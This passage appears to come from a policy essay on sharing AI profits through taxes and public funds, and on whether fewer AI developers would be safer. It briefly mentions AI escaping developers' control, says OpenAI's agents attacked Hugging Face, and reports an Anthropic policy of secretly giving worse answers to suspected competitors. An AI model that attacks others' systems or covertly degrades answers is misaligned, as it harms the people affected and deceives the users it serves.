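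A tax could do more for the people who bear the harm. In the version where the losses fall on the public, the researchers gain a total of 1,000 and the public loses 3,000. A 50% tax on the researchers' gains would raise 500, enough to cover a sixth of the public's loss. Most of the money in AI goes to shareholders, so a tax on companies or their owners could raise much more.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before it could pay for a large public benefit. He uses a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of national income. In his model, AI can do 42% of the tasks in the economy, and running it uses up 60% of what it earns. The government receives a share Θ (theta) of the rest through taxes or public ownership. The productivity that AI needs on those tasks is then proportional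 to

Θ^(−0.66)

so doubling the government's share lowers the requirement by about 37%.

| Government's share | AI productivity needed, compared with today's automation |
|---|---|
| 14.5%, the current effective rate of US federal corporate tax | 5.6 times |
| 33% | 3.2 times |
| 100% | about 1.6 times |

Raising the public share of AI profits from 14.5% to 33% reduces how productive AI must be to fund the payment by more than raising it from 33% to 100% does. Nayebi concludes that governments don't need to nationalise AI companies to share most of the benefit. At the current tax rate, AI would have to be only 3.3 times as productive to fund a smaller payment costing 5% of national income.

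The model assumes that AI creates no new jobs. It also takes the government's share as given, although companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and has built a public fund worth roughly $2 trillion, but companies can't move oil fields to another country. An AI company could put its patents in one country, its data centres in another and its customers' contracts in a third. Nayebi therefore emphasises disclosure, taxes on cross-border payments, and cooperation between governments.

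Public ownership avoids some of these problems, because a shareholder benefits wherever the company books its profits. Singapore can spend up to half the expected long-term return on its national reserves. A country could build a similar fund from shares in AI companies, licence fees or charges for scarce computing power. Early payments might be disappointingly small. If the fund owned a fifth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, its whole stake would be worth only about $900 per American. The stake would be worth much more if AI companies came to own most of the economy, which is the outcome people have in mind when they fear a permanent underclass.

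Public ownership is therefore sensible insurance against that outcome. It could also reduce the fear that makes people rush into large AI firms. But $12,000 a year is below the US poverty line for a person living alone, and few researchers would see it as a substitute for millions of dollars in shares. Norway's fund shows that a government can turn concentrated profits into public wealth, though no country has shown that doing so changes where talented people work.

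Taxing large AI profits can also conflict with promoting competition. In Nayebi's model, an AI industry with only a few firms makes bigger profits, which leaves more to tax. He does not recommend concentration as a way to raise revenue, since customers pay higher prices and depend on fewer suppliers. But a government that spent the revenue on popular payments might become reluctant to allow new competitors that would reduce that revenue.

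### Why fewer developers might be safer

Some people who worry about the power of large AI firms worry even more about AI itself. An advanced model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, or it might escape its developers' control. If these risks are real, having more companies that can build such models could be worse than having a few very rich companies.

One argument for having few AI developers is that each additional one adds risk. If each developer has a 2% chance each year of a disastrous theft or accident, and these risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one disaster is about 8% with four developers and 33% with 20. Fewer developers are also easier to supervise. A government with 100 qualified inspectors could send 25 to each of four companies, but only five to each of 20. The largest companies can also afford better security, and they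 have more to lose from a scandal than a startup that is about to run out of money.

Slowing down would also be easier with fewer developers. If an agreement to pause fails when any developer breaks it, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the agreement has about an 81% chance of lasting with four developers and 36% with 20. Competition adds to the problem by rewarding companies that skip safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can work faster by taking less care. Adding teams to the model usually makes disaster more likely.

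Open-weight models are the hardest case because releasing them frees founders from dependence on a supplier but also frees dangerous users from the supplier's control. A company can shut off a dangerous customer's access to a model on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safety training fairly cheaply.

These are good reasons not to treat dispersal as a goal in itself, but they depend on each developer in a small group being as careful as each developer in a large one. If a lack of competitors and outside critics raised each company's risk from 2% to 10%, four developers would have about a 34% chance of a disaster, slightly more than 20 developers at 2% each. OpenAI was one of the richest developers in the world when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

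Konwinski accepts that the dangers of advanced AI are real and that restricting access can seem reasonable. But he thinks safety depends on people finding and correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation, and that outsiders can't do this without studying the most advanced models. He cites an Anthropic policy that let its product secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objects that a private company assumed it was entitled to make the decision at all.

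Inspectors can visit four companies more thoroughly than 20, but having only a few developers makes supervision easier only while governments are stronger than the companies. If a company became rich enough to choose its regulators, or if the government itself wanted to use AI to escape elections and courts, concentration would make the abuse easier. A would-be dictator, for example, would have to win over four companies instead of 20.

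No one can reliably estimate how likely either danger is, so the right number of developers depends partly on which one someone considers more likely. The case for having few developers is strongest if one stolen or carelessly built model could kill millions of people, while the case for many is strongest if AI can be made safe but gives lasting power to whoever controls it.

### More control without more developers

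Some measures spread power without increasing the number of companies that build the most advanced AI. Marciniak thinks private power over a technology is most dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions and have no way to challenge them. New competitors mainly make a provider easier to replace. Even if there were only four developers, a government could reduce secrecy by requiring them to disclose more, and could give people a way to appeal by letting an independent body overrule some of the developers' decisions.

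Public computing could serve the same purpose. Marciniak asks whether universities have enough computing power to test companies' claims and find risks without depending on the companies they are studying. Testing an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one, so a budget like NAIRR's would go much further if spent on testing. Publicly funded testing would also give researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems jobs outside the companies that own them. Companies would have to give these researchers reliable access to their models, and the law would probably have to require this.

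Limits on non-competes fit this approach fairly well, since they help people leave without paying anyone to build another large model. They carry some risk, because people who leave may take dangerous knowledge to a less careful employer. Trade secret law covers part of this risk, and governments could add narrow restrictions on security information without stopping people from changing jobs.

Shares held by a public fund would spread the profits in the same way, but they would leave the founders in charge if they carried no votes. A fund with many votes could make a company slow down, but whichever politicians controlled the fund would hold that power. Norway keeps its fund at some distance from day-to-day politics and spreads its investments over thousands of companies, so it rarely owns more than a small part of any one. An AI fund would be harder to run, because it would hold large stakes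 in a few companies that the same government has to regulate.
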